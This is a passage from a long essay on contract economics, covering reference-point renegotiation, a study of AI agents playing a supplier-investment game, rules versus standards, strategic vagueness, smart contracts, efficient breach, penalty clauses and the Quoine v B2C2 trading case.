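Ordinary fairness could explain why many sellers invested without a contract, since they may have trusted buyers to share the gain. It does not easily explain why the renegotiable option raised the investment rate. With or without the option, the buyer can name any price after the investment, so a buyer who cares about the seller's income should offer the same amount, and the seller should expect it.

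Hoppe and Schmitz suggested that the contract acts as a reference point, an idea Hart and Moore developed in 2008. People compare what they get with what the contract led them to expect, and they resent getting less. A supplier who has adapted the unit may feel entitled to the 15 named in the option and reject a much lower price, even if refusing leaves her worse off. If the customer expects this, he offers more or uses the option.

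This resentment has to be strong to protect the investment. Suppose that accepting a price *p* below 15 bothers the supplier as much as losing *r* for each unit of the shortfall. She rejects the offer if

*r*(15 − *p*) > *p*.

She can make the customer pay at least the 8 she has spent only if she is willing to reject any lower offer. That requires *r* to be at least 8/7, so a shortfall of 1 has to bother her more than losing 1 in cash.

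Other experiments support the idea that contracts affect later bargaining in this way. In *Reference Points in Renegotiations*, Bartling and Schmidt (2012) found that an initial contract strongly affected how people renegotiated. Fehr, Hart and Zehnder found that contracts still serve as reference points when the parties can make informal agreements or revise the terms.

### The same game between AI agents

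Yao and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol play the game with the same values, stated in thousands of dollars. Each agent acted for a company and received the full rules and instructions to maximise the company's profit. The 96 scenarios covered deals such as an aquarium buying a water treatment unit, and all the amounts were tripled in half of them. They also added a no-contract version whose prompt mentioned 15 as a common but non-binding price.

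The two models played each version in three pairings, Claude selling to GPT, GPT selling to Claude and GPT selling to itself. The table gives the share of deals in which the seller adapted the unit:

| Terms | People | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| No contract | 22 of 53 (41.5%) | 0 of 288 |
| Non-binding reference price | Not tested | 0 of 288 |
| Fixed price | 15 of 64 (23.4%) | 0 of 288 |
| Renegotiable option | 43 of 64 (67.2%) | 0 of 288 |
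| Binding option | 50 of 55 (90.9%) | 288 of 288 |

Every AI buyer refused to sign when the price was fixed. As the theory predicts, no seller adapted the unit in any of the 864 deals that had either no contract, a reference price or a renegotiable option.

Because no seller adapted under these terms, the games did not show what a buyer would have paid for an adapted unit. Yao and colleagues therefore asked new buyer agents directly. None offered more than $1,000 for a unit worth $22,000 to its company, and none used the renegotiable option. The researchers also let buyers continue their own earlier conversations. Some Claude buyers then offered at least the $8,000 cost of adaptation, in 11 of 64 cases without a contract and 3 of 64 with the option. But on average, adapting the unit would have raised the offer by $1,430 at most.

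They also tested whether sellers would refuse a low price after adapting the unit, as the reference-point theory suggests. All 768 seller agents accepted, whether they were offered the smallest positive amount or half the cost of the adaptation. One Claude seller explained that in a one-time deal "rejecting buys no future leverage".

The results gave one small sign that a named price might matter. When the agents gave no written reasons, Claude sellers rejected offers of exactly zero in 21 of 65 cases under the renegotiable option, but in only 2 of 96 without a contract. However, rejecting zero costs the seller nothing, and a buyer can avoid the problem by offering $1,000.

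The results were nearly the same when the prompts left out the instruction to maximise profit, which might have led the agents to play by the textbook. They were also similar when the prompts described the deal in plain language or didn't say it was a one-off. Across all the versions, 5,194 sellers reached the decision under terms where theory predicts no investment, and only two adapted the unit. One of them, run by a third model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, expected the buyer to pay the full 22. The buyer offered 1, and the seller accepted and lost 7.

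Yao and colleagues also changed the numbers so that adapting the unit would reduce the seller's profit. For instance, they set the option price below the value of the basic unit, so that the buyer would buy it even without the adaptation. Of 185 sellers who faced such a decision, 184 did not adapt, so the sellers were not just following a rule that binding options make investment safe.

When the seller made the final offer, the results reversed. Without a contract, a seller can ask for almost 22 for an adapted unit and earn about 14 after costs, compared with 10 for a basic one. All 192 sellers adapted. With the renegotiable option, the buyer can insist on paying 15 for an adapted unit, which leaves the seller with 7, while a basic unit still sells for about 10. None of the 192 sellers adapted. By capping the price, the option prevented an investment that would have happened without it.

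The comparison with people is limited because Hoppe and Schmitz ran their experiment separately, with different instructions and incentives. The AI agents also met only once, could not exchange free-form messages and had a single offer to accept or reject. They might behave differently if they bargained over several rounds or had a reputation to protect. Yao and colleagues did not test people against agents, so we do not know whether an AI buyer would make better offers to a human seller who might refuse.

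Within those limits, a company should not assume that a clause that has worked between people will also protect its AI agent. If the reference-point explanation is right, the renegotiable option helps a human supplier because the customer thinks the supplier might turn down money out of resentment. That threat is absent when the supplier is an AI agent that always takes the money.

The supplier could try to restore the threat by ordering her agent to reject anything below 15 for an adapted unit, like a buyer who orders his agent to refuse every test offer. But once the 8 is spent, she gains by withdrawing the order. The order therefore works only if the customer believes she cannot withdraw it, which requires the same kind of commitment as the binding option.

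## Precise rules, general standards and deliberate vagueness

A rule fixes in advance what counts as compliance. An option to buy at 15, for example, sets an exact price, which a program can apply without help. Many contracts also contain standards, such as "reasonable efforts", and someone has to decide later what these require.

Scott and Triantis (2006), in *Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design*, compare a duty to deliver a widget weighing ten pounds with a duty to deliver a widget of merchantable quality. Under the first, a court only has to decide what the widget weighed, using evidence such as what each side's agent saw on the scales. Under the second, it must first decide which properties make a widget merchantable, and weight may be only one of them.

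Rules are not always simpler than standards. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) treats how much detail there is and when someone supplies it as separate questions. A one-line speed limit and a 50-page price list are both rules, because people can read them before they act.

### Vague, ambiguous and silent terms

Consider three clauses from a supply contract:

- **Vague:** "The supplier will use reasonable efforts to deliver quickly." Thomas (2025) defines a term as vague to the extent that its interpreter has to provide its content.
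- **Ambiguous:** "Delivery is due on 04/05/2027." This means either April 5 or May 4, and nothing in between.
- **Silent:** "The supplier will sell units at 15 each." The clause leaves out how many.

Each causes a different problem for a programmer. A computer will read the date in one of the two ways, which may not be the one the customer meant. It can prompt the customer to enter the missing quantity. But it cannot apply "reasonable efforts" until someone replaces the phrase with a test.

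### When a rule is worth writing

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compared the costs of the two kinds of law, and the same reasoning applies to contracts. Let D be the extra cost of drafting a rule, *n* the number of contracts that will use it, and *p* the chance that the event it covers will occur in any one of them. If judging an event costs *r* under the rule and *s* under the standard, the rule is cheaper when

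D + *npr* < *nps*.

Suppose the rule costs 500 to draft, the event has a 1% chance of occurring, and judging it costs 5 under the rule and 200 under the standard. The expected costs are:

| Number of contracts | Rule | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500.05 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 550 | 2,000 |

The rule costs less overall from the 257th contract on. It therefore makes sense for an insurer with thousands of identical policies, but not for two companies with a single unusual deal. Kaplow also counted what private parties spend on applying the law to themselves. If advice about the standard costs 1 more per contract than advice about the rule, the rule costs less overall from the 170th contract on.

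Automation lowers the threshold only slightly, from 257 contracts to just over 250, if a program applies the rule for free. But if writing and testing the program raises the drafting cost to 1,000, the threshold rises to just over 500.

Drafting costs explain some vague terms, but they do not explain vagueness in very large deals well. A company that agrees to buy another can usually withdraw if the target suffers a "material adverse change" before the sale closes. *Strategic Vagueness in Contract Design* (Choi and Triantis, 2010) points out that a numerical limit would be easy to draft, since earnings, revenue and share prices are readily available. The $2.65 billion purchase of Goodman Global, for example, required the company to reach earnings of $255 million in 2007. Few agreements include such a requirement. Lawyers predicted more precise clauses after the attacks of September 11, 2001,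 and again after the credit crisis, but Choi and Triantis saw little sign of them.

Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart (2023) note in *More is Less* that few contracts in 2020 contained a pandemic clause. They know of no rush to add one since, although a pandemic is easy to describe and no longer hard to imagine. They suggest that including a clause about one event can make it harder to renegotiate after a different event.

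Suppose an unexpected change would bring the parties a gain of 10, and each feels entitled to 60% of it. Their claims add up to 12, so together they are disappointed by 2. If each unit of disappointment leads to careless work that costs the other side 0.5, they lose 1. Now suppose the contract had included a clause for a similar event, and each side treats it as a precedent in its own favour. If their claims rise to 8 each, they are disappointed by 6 and lose 3. The clause still helps in the event it covers, so leaving it out makes sense only if the harm it does in other events outweighs that help.

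Another objection is that nobody drafts contracts by minimising joint costs. Thomas argues in *Rational Contract Design* that each party withholds information and puts its own costs first, and that human drafters cannot fully compare costs and benefits anyway. He recommends a decision tree for choosing between vague and precise terms. Kaplow's formula is still useful as a rough guide to which clauses are worth drafting precisely.

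### Waiting for better information

A judge who decides later also knows more about what happened. Suppose a distributor had promised in 2019 to present a product at ten trade fairs a year. When the pandemic closed the fairs in 2020, the number attended would no longer have measured the distributor's effort. Under a promise of "reasonable efforts", a court could have looked at online demonstrations instead.

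Scott and Triantis call such measures proxies. The parties choose them when they write a rule, and the court chooses them when it applies a standard, after each side has proposed the ones that suit it. The parties often know their business better than a judge does, but the judge knows what happened after they signed. Scott and Triantis therefore expect parties to use rules when the best proxy is the same whatever happens, and standards when it depends on events. Contracts can also combine the two, for instance by using a few precise terms to limit what the court may consider.

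The same choice arises with damages. The parties can fix a sum in advance or leave the court to estimate the victim's loss from market prices. A fixed sum is better if the parties already know things about the loss that a court could not learn from the market.

Standards also save money because nobody has to apply them to events that never occur, and because the parties may settle without a trial. But the benefit of hindsight depends on the judge's ability to use it. Choi and Triantis warn that a court may be unable to sort through both sides' self-interested claims in a complicated case.

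### Lawsuits as a filter

Choi and Triantis argue that the cost of going to court can itself be useful. In their example, a buyer agrees to pay 100 for a company (all figures are in millions of dollars). Before the sale closes, the seller can spend 40 on things like customer relations and staff morale. If she does, the company is worth 100 to the buyer and 80 to her, rather than 50 and 40. The investment raises the total gain, after its cost, from 50 to 60, but a court would find it hard to check whether she made it.

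Suppose the seller makes the final offer in any renegotiation. Her results under three kinds of contract are:

| Buyer's right to withdraw | She invests | She does not |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 100 |
| If a measure such as reported earnings is low; the measure is right 75% of the time | 60 | 62.5 |
| If a court finds a material adverse change; the court is right 60% of the time and a lawsuit costs each side 25 | 60 | 50 |

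With the numerical measure, a seller who has not invested still has a 25% chance of a high reading, in which case the buyer must pay the full 100. She can expect to receive 0.75 × 50 + 0.25 × 100 = 62.5, so she does not invest. A buyer who foresees this will pay no more than 50.

Under the vague clause, she would have to sue to get the full price. This would bring her

0.4 × (100 − 40) − 25 = −1,

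so she accepts 50 instead. Investing now pays. Choi and Triantis conclude that a vague clause can work better than a precise one even if the court is less accurate than the number, because only a seller with a good case will sue.

The example does not quite show this. A seller who has invested would not sue either, since her expected gain from suing would be 0.6 × (100 − 80) − 25 = −13. She gets the full price only because she makes the final offer, and if she makes that offer, she would invest even without a contract. At a price of 100, legal costs could deter the seller who failed to invest without also deterring the one who invested only if the court were right more than 75% of the time.

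Choi and Triantis also suggest repairing it by setting the stakes of a lawsuit in the contract. Suppose a seller who wins in court receives a fixed payment of 50 and keeps the company. Her expected gain from suing is then 0.6 × 50 − 25 = 5 if she has invested and 0.4 × 50 − 25 = −5 if she has not. Her threat to sue is therefore credible only if she has invested, even though the court is wrong 40% of the time.

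They make a related argument about sellers who know more than the buyer at signing. Suppose a good company is worth 100 to the buyer and 70 to its owner, while a bad one is worth 60 and 50. If a high price is the owner's only way to signal quality, the buyer has to reject four out of five offers at 100 to keep owners of bad companies from asking that price. A right to withdraw based on a 75% accurate measure reduces the rejections to one in five, and a vague clause reduces them to zero, because the owner of a bad company would lose 5 on average by suing. But the owner of a good company could not afford to sue either, so this again depends on the buyer not abusing the clause.

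In a study of franchising, *Effects of Contract Ambiguity in Interorganizational Governance*, Zheng, Griffith and colleagues (2020) found that unclear duties for the franchisor can deter litigation and encourage the two sides to solve problems together. But fewer lawsuits don't necessarily mean that vagueness filters out only weak cases, since a franchisee with a good case may also give up.

A program could imitate legal costs by charging a fee for each claim. But Choi and Triantis stress that in litigation the claimant has to pay before she knows the result. If the contract depends on a published share price, she already knows whether she will win. A seller who has not invested would then pay the fee whenever the price favoured her, just as a seller who has invested would.

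### Leaving out terms that a court could check

*Incomplete Contracts and Strategic Ambiguity* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1998) showed that if a court cannot verify part of a deal, the parties may do better to leave out other parts that it could verify. For example, a contract might fix the price but not the quantity, so that the buyer can respond to poor quality by ordering less.

Suppose a supplier makes parts for 4 each and sells them to a customer for 6 each. The supplier can also spend 6 on better tools, which improve the quality of the parts. The customer can use ten parts. Good parts are worth 9 each to him. Poor parts are worth 7 each for the first five and 5 each for the next five.

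If the contract requires the customer to buy ten parts, the supplier earns 20 without the tools and 14 with them, so she does not buy them and the customer gains nothing. If he may choose the quantity after inspecting a sample, he orders ten parts if they are good and five if they are poor. The supplier then earns 14 with the tools and 10 without them, so she buys them. Their combined gain rises from 20 to 44.

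But the price has to stay fixed. Otherwise, a customer who is free to order nothing could demand a discount once the supplier has paid for the tools.

*Strategic Incomplete Contracts* (Erkal, Wu and Roe, 2014) tested the theory in a laboratory. Buyers offered sellers a price, a bonus and a quality level from 1 to 15. When a computer could enforce every level, 81% of trades used a complete contract. In another version, the computer could check only whether quality was at least 5, as a court might recognise a defective product but not an excellent one. Buyers could still write a complete contract for quality 5, but when the pair had an 80% chance of trading again, about 65% of trades used an incomplete one.

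Executives' contracts also provide evidence. In *Incomplete Contracts and Strategic Ambiguity*, Sanga (2017) reasoned that a term the law refuses to enforce should have the same effect as one a court cannot verify. California does not enforce promises not to work for a competitor. Sanga's 2018 article reports that large firms in California, but not elsewhere, pay severance in instalments at their own discretion to induce former executives to keep such promises. A firm could easily write a fixed schedule of payments, but it could then not withhold them from an executive who joined a competitor.

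Code can express this kind of incompleteness. A program can fix the price, let the customer enter a quantity and collect the right amount. But a programmer may also fix the quantity because it is easy to check, which would remove the supplier's reason to buy the tools.

### Agreeing to disagree

Parties sometimes sign a contract knowing that they disagree, which the legal scholar Omri Ben-Shahar has called agreeing to disagree. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner, quoted by Choi and Triantis, wrote that "deliberate ambiguity may be a necessary condition of making the contract".

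Suppose a deal is worth 20 in total, and there is a 5% chance of a new tax that neither side wants to pay. If the parties try to settle now who would pay it, there is a 15% chance that the talks will collapse, for an expected loss of 3. If they leave the contract vague and the tax would lead to a dispute costing 40, the expected loss is only 2, so they should leave it vague. If the chance of the tax were 10%, the expected cost of a dispute would be 4, and they should settle the question now.

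The people negotiating the deal may not make this calculation honestly. An investment banker who gets paid only if the deal is signed has little reason to care about a lawsuit three years later. Choi and Triantis doubt that this explains vague terms in the largest mergers, where clients supervise their advisers closely.

The parties may also leave a clause vague because proposing a precise one would suggest that they expect trouble. But merging companies negotiate the payments for a failed deal in detail, so they are evidently willing to discuss failure. They may still find its causes more awkward to discuss.

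A program cannot leave the tax question vague in this way. It has to charge one party, split the bill or wait for someone to decide, and the parties have to choose one of these when they sign.

### Naming a judge in the code

Sklaroff (2017), in *Smart Contracts and the Cost of Inflexibility*, argues that code-only contracts give up the benefits of flexibility. Automation requires fully defined terms, which are expensive to write when conditions are volatile or uncertain. Anonymous parties also cannot rely on the customs of their trade to give a term its meaning. Sklaroff adds that parties lose the freedom to overlook a breach.

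He compares smart contracts with electronic data interchange, a 1970s system for exchanging business documents between computers. Its supporters also expected it to replace paper contracts. It lowered some costs, but people went on making agreements in the usual way.

A program can leave the interpretation of a standard to a named arbitrator. It can hold the customer's 15 and pay out when the arbitrator signs a decision with her private key. If the program accepts any amount from 0 to 15, she can also order a partial refund. Because the program holds the money, the customer cannot hide it and the supplier does not have to worry about collecting it.

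But the code specifies only who decides and what happens to the money. The arbitrator has to find the standard in the written agreement and the customs of the trade. The parties could replace "reasonable efforts" with "merchantable quality", and so give the supplier a completely different duty, without changing a line of code. They also still pay for the arbitrator's time, so most of the 200 for judging an event in the earlier calculation would remain.

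### Contracts that state only a goal

The legal scholars Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett have proposed a more ambitious solution that they call self-driving contracts. The parties state a general goal, and software uses current data to turn that goal into specific terms as they are needed. The parties would not have to work out every detail when they sign, as with a standard, but each would still know what to do before acting, as with a rule.

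For example, the power plant and the coal mine could replace their list of impurities with the goal of keeping costs low, and software would set the permitted level of ash each month. But somebody has to define "costs". Suppose cleaner coal would cost the mine 8 more and save the plant 3. Software that minimises their joint costs would not order it, but software that minimises only the plant's costs would, and the two sides together would lose 5.

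Cleaner coal serves the joint goal if it would save the plant 12, but the mine still loses 8 unless another term compensates it. The parties must therefore agree on a precise objective and on how to divide the gains. If the objective leaves out something they care about, such as wear on the boiler, the software will not account for it, just as the fruit carrier neglected careful handling when its pay depended only on temperature.

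Software that also settles disputes for free would remove the filter that legal costs provide. In the merger example, suppose the software has probability *a* of correctly deciding whether the company's value has fallen. A seller who has not invested can expect 50*a* + 100(1 − *a*), compared with 60 if she invests. She will therefore invest only if the software is right more than 80% of the time. Determining whether language models can judge unclear terms that accurately requires evidence about how they read contracts.

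### Cheaper drafting and cheaper disputes

AI might also change the contracts people write in ordinary language. Thompson (2024), in *AI and the law*, describes a buyer of a used van deciding how many gaps to fill in the contract. He fills the most important gaps first, so each further clause prevents fewer disputes and takes more work. He stops when the next clause would take more work than it is worth.

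AI makes clauses cheaper to draft, which leads him to fill more gaps. But it also makes lawyers cheaper to hire for a dispute, so each clause saves him less and he fills fewer. Suppose there are 100 gaps, and filling gap number *x* costs *x* and saves 100 − *x* in expected dispute costs. The results are:

| Change | Gaps filled |
|---|---|
| None | 50 |
| Drafting costs fall by half | 66 |
| Dispute costs fall by half | 33 |
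| Both fall by half | 50 |

Thompson assumes that the two effects are similar in size, and predicts that the result then depends on how quickly the costs and benefits change as people add clauses. He expects more complete contracts for commercial property and large infrastructure projects, where any remaining gap could be expensive, and less complete ones for commodities and mass consumer goods. His prediction depends on how one measures the effects. If AI cuts both costs by the same percentage, as in the last row, the number of gaps stays the same whatever the slopes of the two curves, so which cost falls further matters more than the slopes.

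Thompson doubts that generative AI will make it much cheaper to verify what happened or to enforce a right. Its main effect on disputes is to make legal work cheaper, which could bring more cases to trial. Suppose the van explodes and the buyer sues for 100. He thinks he has a 70% chance of winning, while the seller puts it at 50%. If a trial costs each of them 15, he will accept any settlement above 55 and she will pay up to 65, so they can agree. If a trial costs each of them only 8, he wants at least 62 and she will pay no more than 58, so they go to court and together spend 16 that a settlement would have saved.

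Cheaper lawsuits can also weaken a vague clause that relies on the cost of suing. In the merger example, a fixed payment of 50 deterred the seller who had not invested because suing cost her 25. If AI reduces that cost to 20, she breaks even by suing, and she profits if it falls any further. The parties could deter her again by lowering the payment to 40, but they would have to predict the cost of a lawsuit when they sign the contract.

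## Breach, excuse and choosing not to enforce

A missed deadline does not always create a legal claim. Suppose a supplier promises to deliver on Monday but delivers on Thursday. If she forgot, or sent her truck to a better-paying customer, she has breached the contract, which means she failed to do what it requires without a legal excuse. If a flood closed every road, the law may excuse her, and she then owes nothing for the delay. If the customer tells her that he will not claim for the delay, he has waived his right to do so and may be unable to revive it. If he keeps that right but chooses not to use it, his choice is called forbearance.

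A program that checks for delivery by midnight on Monday receives the same input in all these cases. It also cannot determine whether a breach is efficient, meaning that the breach saves or earns one party more than it costs the other.

### When delivery wastes money

Suppose a buyer agrees to pay 100 on delivery for a machine worth 120 to him. Before the seller starts work, her cost rises to 150. Building the machine would now waste 30, because it would cost 150 to make and be worth only 120.

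The usual remedy for breach is expectation damages, a payment that leaves the victim as well off as performance would have. Here that is 120 − 100 = 20. The seller would lose 50 by delivering, so she pays the 20 instead.

A court could also order her to deliver, which lawyers call specific performance. Or a program could hold a deposit of 200 from her and give it to the buyer if no machine arrives. She would rather lose 50 by building the machine than lose the deposit, so she builds it.

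| Terms | What the seller does | Seller | Buyer | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation damages of 20 | Pays 20 | −20 | 20 | 0 |
| Forced performance | Delivers | −50 | 20 | −30 |
| Forfeited deposit of 200 | Delivers | −50 | 20 | −30 |
| Forced performance or deposit, with a negotiated release | Pays 35 | −35 | 35 | 0 |

If the seller pays the buyer between 20 and 50 to release her from the contract, both are better off than with delivery, and a payment of 35 splits the saving equally. But if the program returns the deposit only when a sensor in the buyer's factory detects the machine, the seller has to build it to recover the deposit, whatever the two agree. If the program relies on the buyer's confirmation instead, he can confirm a delivery that never happened, but he has to trust her to pay him afterwards.

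The price of a release also depends on timing. While the seller can still build the machine, she will pay no more than 50 for one. Once it is too late to build, she stands to lose the whole deposit, so the buyer can demand almost 200.

A seller who must pay *D* for not delivering will deliver as long as her cost is no more than 100 + *D*. With damages of 20, she delivers if her cost is no more than 120, which is what the machine is worth to the buyer. With a deposit of 200, she delivers even if her cost is as high as 300.

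### The case for efficient breach and its critics

Most American judges follow Oliver Wendell Holmes on this subject, according to Wilkinson-Ryan and Hoffman in *Breach Is For Suckers* (2010). In 1897, Holmes described the duty to keep a contract as "a prediction that you must pay damages if you do not keep it". Economists later gave a reason for leaving the choice to the party who would have to perform. Their argument has four premises:

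- Damages give the victim everything that performance would have given.
- A party who must pay such damages will break the contract only if this saves or earns more than the victim loses.
- Paying damages costs less than negotiating a release.
- The victim has no claim to performance beyond what it is worth in money.

In practice, damages often don't cover the victim's full loss. Wilkinson-Ryan and Hoffman note that courts do not compensate victims for losses they could have avoided, cannot prove with enough certainty or could not have expected the other side to foresee. Lawsuits are also expensive and unpredictable. If the seller expects to pay only 12 in damages on average, she will break the contract whenever her cost is above 112. If her cost is 115, breaking it would destroy a gain of 5.

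Another objection is that bargaining makes the remedy matter less. If negotiating a release costs nothing, forced performance wastes nothing, and the remedy affects only how the two sides divide the saving of 30. Ian Macneil argued in 1982 that the theory simply assumed that disputing damages after a breach was cheaper than negotiating a release before one. But the remedy may affect whether people bargain at all. *How Law Frames Moral Intuitions*, an article in the Arizona Law Review, reports an experiment in which people's willingness to bargain depended strongly on whether specific performance was the default remedy.

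The philosopher Seana Shiffrin objected in 2007 that the law of breach departs from the morality of promises. On this view, a seller who has promised a machine owes the buyer the machine, and only he can release her from that duty. She should therefore ask him before abandoning the work. Asking would also give him a chance to share in the saving, whereas expectation damages leave all of it to her.

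Daniel Markovits and Alan Schwartz replied in 2011 that a contract may already contain the choice to pay. The seller then promises to deliver or to hand over the buyer's expected gain, and she keeps her promise either way. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the machine will cost 80 to build and a 10% chance that it will cost 150. If the seller must always deliver for 100, she earns on average

0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 50 = 13.

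If she may deliver or pay, she can earn the same amount at a price of 97:

0.9 × 17 − 0.1 × 23 = 13.

The buyer now gains 23 whatever happens, instead of 20. A buyer who understood this would prefer the cheaper contract if he could count on receiving the 23 without a lawsuit. The argument therefore depends partly on whether people understand their contracts this way.

### How people judge breach

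Most people do not seem to. In Wilkinson-Ryan and Jonathan Baron's *Moral Judgment and Moral Heuristics in Breach of Contract* (2009), people read about breaches and set damages that averaged 2.19 times the expectation measure, as Wilkinson-Ryan and Hoffman report. At that rate, damages for the machine would be about 44 instead of 20, and the seller would build it at any cost up to 144.

People rated the breach above 5 on average, on a scale from 1 (not immoral) to 7 (extremely immoral), even when they had chosen the damages themselves. In a case about a home renovation, 75% said the contractor should do the work rather than pay damages, and 66.7% wanted a court to order it.

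People also judged a contractor more harshly for leaving for a better-paid job than for leaving to avoid a loss. *Unbundling Efficient Breach* draws the same distinction between a restaurant that cannot afford to replace its chef in a hurry and one that gets a better offer for the room. The seller of the machine is avoiding a loss, so people would probably judge her less severely than the theory's critics might expect. A program would charge her the same amount whether she was avoiding a loss or seeking a gain.

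Wilkinson-Ryan and Hoffman attribute anger at breach to feeling like a "sucker". In their experiments, people were most outraged when the victim had agreed to the deal and the other side had deliberately profited at the victim's expense.

Moral objections do not necessarily stop people who have money at stake. For *Demand for Breach* (Wilkinson-Ryan, 2014), pairs of people played a game with real payments. One player could give up $4 of her $6, and her partner would then receive $12. He could promise beforehand to send back $6. After the money had moved, he unexpectedly got the chance to spend $10 of it on an easy task that paid more, which left only $2 for her. Of the 43 people who faced this decision, the following numbers were willing to break their promise:

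| Extra profit from breaking the promise | People willing to break it (out of 43) |
|---|---|
| $5 | 8 |
| $7 | 13 |
| $10 | 18 |
| $12 | 22 |
| $18 | 28 |
| $24 | 31 |

Breaking the promise cost the other player $4, so it raised the pair's total income in every row. More than a quarter still refused to break it for $24. But the other player received no compensation, so the results are better evidence about promise-breaking in general than about efficient breach.

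In another experiment, reported in *Do Liquidated Damages Encourage Breach?* (Wilkinson-Ryan, 2010), people were more willing to break a contract that stated the damages than one that left them to the law. This fits Markovits and Schwartz's account, since stating the damages may make paying them look like part of the deal.

In a laboratory experiment, Hoeppner, Freund and Depoorter (2017) found that people performed less well when the parties had set the damages themselves than when the damages were set from outside. The pairs also gained less in total. The researchers suggest that a clause fixing damages provokes resentment and makes carelessness more tempting. A contract enforced by code usually has to state the sum, so the parties cannot avoid this risk by leaving the damages to a court.

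### Penalties that code collects first

Supply contracts routinely fix the damages for late delivery, as Landeo and Spier (2024) note. American courts generally enforce these "liquidated damages" if they are a reasonable estimate of the loss. Courts refuse to enforce a penalty, a sum well above the loss that is used to force performance. A deposit of 200 to cover a loss of 20 would almost certainly count as a penalty.

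The traditional reason is that contract law compensates victims and does not punish. Economists add that a penalty can force wasteful performance, as it does with the machine. It can also tempt the buyer to obstruct delivery. He gains 20 if the machine arrives and 200 if it does not, so he might keep the factory gate locked on the last day.

Critics answer that the parties may have good reasons to agree on a large sum. Charles Goetz and Robert Scott argued in 1977 that it can insure a buyer against a loss he could never prove in court. A seller with no reputation may also offer a penalty to show that she intends to deliver. British courts have become more tolerant of such clauses. In 2015, the UK Supreme Court upheld an £85 charge for overstaying in a car park because the operator had a legitimate interest in keeping spaces free, even though it had lost nothing directly.

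Under a paper contract, the buyer would have to sue for the 200, and a court would probably award him only 20. If a program has already paid him the deposit, the seller has to sue to recover the other 180. Suppose a lawsuit costs her 60 and she has an 80% chance of winning. She can expect to gain

0.8 × 180 − 60 = 84,

so she sues. If the deal were a tenth of the size and the lawsuit still cost 60, she could expect to recover only 14.4 and would let the buyer keep the money.

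The penalty would therefore stand in small deals, even though no court would have enforced it. It could also stand in large ones if the seller cannot identify the buyer. As Frankenreiter points out, the legal system can often thwart code, but this is most useful to people who have enough at stake to sue and know who the other party is.

### Exits a program can offer

Some ways out of a contract are easy to write as code:

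- A priced exit ends the contract when the seller pays 20. This matches expectation damages as long as the machine is worth 120 to the buyer. If its value to him rises to 140, the right payment is 40, but the program can adjust the price only if that value follows some published figure.
- A grace period gives the seller three extra days, for example, and then deducts 2 from the price for each further day.
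- A release returns the deposit when both parties sign. This saves the 30 in the machine case, but it also allows the hold-up that a ban on renegotiation is meant to prevent.

Legal excuses are harder to program. Hardship means a party can still perform, but doing so is far more burdensome than anyone expected. Frustration means an event has destroyed the purpose of the contract, as the king's illness did for the man who had rented rooms to watch the coronation procession. Mistake means a party signed because of a false belief.

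Since 2016, French law has allowed a party to request renegotiation if an unforeseeable change makes performance excessively expensive, unless that party accepted the risk. If the talks fail, a judge may eventually revise or end the contract. A program could detect a 50% rise in steel prices, but it could not determine whether the seller should have foreseen the rise or had accepted the risk in return for a higher price.

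### Trades at 250 times the market rate

The Singapore Court of Appeal heard a dispute over contractual mistake in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded there with automated software. On April 13, 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that placed most of the exchange's standing offers to buy and sell. The program lost its outside price data and stopped placing new orders, so the number of offers on the exchange gradually fell.

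By April 19, very few prices were left. The exchange's software calculated from them that two customers who had borrowed ether could no longer cover their loans, and it automatically bought ether for them at the best price available. B2C2's software also lacked price data, so it used a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether, which its programmer had set for such situations. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin per ether.

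Thirteen trades went through at 9.99999 or 10 bitcoin per ether, about 250 times the market rate. B2C2 received 3,092.517116 bitcoin for 309.2518 ether, which would have sold for about 12.4 bitcoin at the normal rate. One of the customers on the other side had only about 13.5 bitcoin in its account when the exchange sold some 3,000 on its behalf.

Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, although its terms described filled orders as "irreversible". B2C2 sued for breach of contract and won, with one of the five judges dissenting. Quoine had posted a warning that it might cancel trades based on an "aberrant value". The court held that the warning was not part of the contract, because Quoine had not told users about the change. In any case, the warning covered only prices the system had got wrong, and B2C2's software had quoted the price its programmer had chosen.

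Quoine's main defence was mistake. In Singapore, a contract is void if one side is mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side knows it. A more flexible rule can apply if the other side should have known and acted unconscionably. But nobody knew about these trades until after they happened. The majority therefore looked at what B2C2's programmer, Maxime Boonen, had known between writing the software and the trades. They asked whether he had set the fallback price expecting that only someone making a mistake would accept it, and intending to take advantage of that.

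The trial judge had found that Boonen mainly wanted to keep the software running and protect B2C2 in unusual conditions, and the majority accepted that finding. They added that the customers had been wrong about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the trades.

The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning the circumstances. Boonen emailed Quoine at 6:15 the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown", so he had evidently recognised the error at once. The majority's test makes automatic trades more certain, but it may favour a programmer who never asks why anyone would accept an absurd price. Mance's test avoids this problem but leaves some uncertainty about how absurd a price must be to qualify. Both tests depend on evidence that was not available to the trading programs.

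Although B2C2 won, the trial judge refused to order Quoine to return the bitcoin because its price had risen so much that returning it would have caused Quoine substantial hardship. B2C2 had to seek damages instead.

A simple check against the exchange's own records could have prevented much of the trouble, because they showed that the customer did not have 3,000 bitcoin to sell. A rule against prices far from the market rate would have been less reliable because the exchange had lost its market data. Such a rule can also block genuine trades in a crash.

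### Rights people choose not to use

People often don't pursue valid claims. *Book-Smart, Not Street-Smart* (Levy, 2017) argues that supporters of smart contracts overlook how people use contracts to manage their relationships, and it describes three common practices.

People sometimes include contract terms that courts won't enforce. Some employers forbid workers to join a competitor even where state law makes the ban void, and workers who don't know this may obey it. Some couples sign "pay if you stray" clauses, which require an unfaithful spouse to pay the other. Many courts refuse to enforce these clauses, but each spouse still learns from them what the other expects. If a program held the couple's money and collected the payment, the penalty would take effect even where a court would have refused to enforce it.

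People also leave terms underspecified. Levy cites Stewart Macaulay's 1963 interview study, which found that businessmen often planned their dealings only loosely. Insisting on every detail could suggest distrust and make a partner do no more than the contract required.

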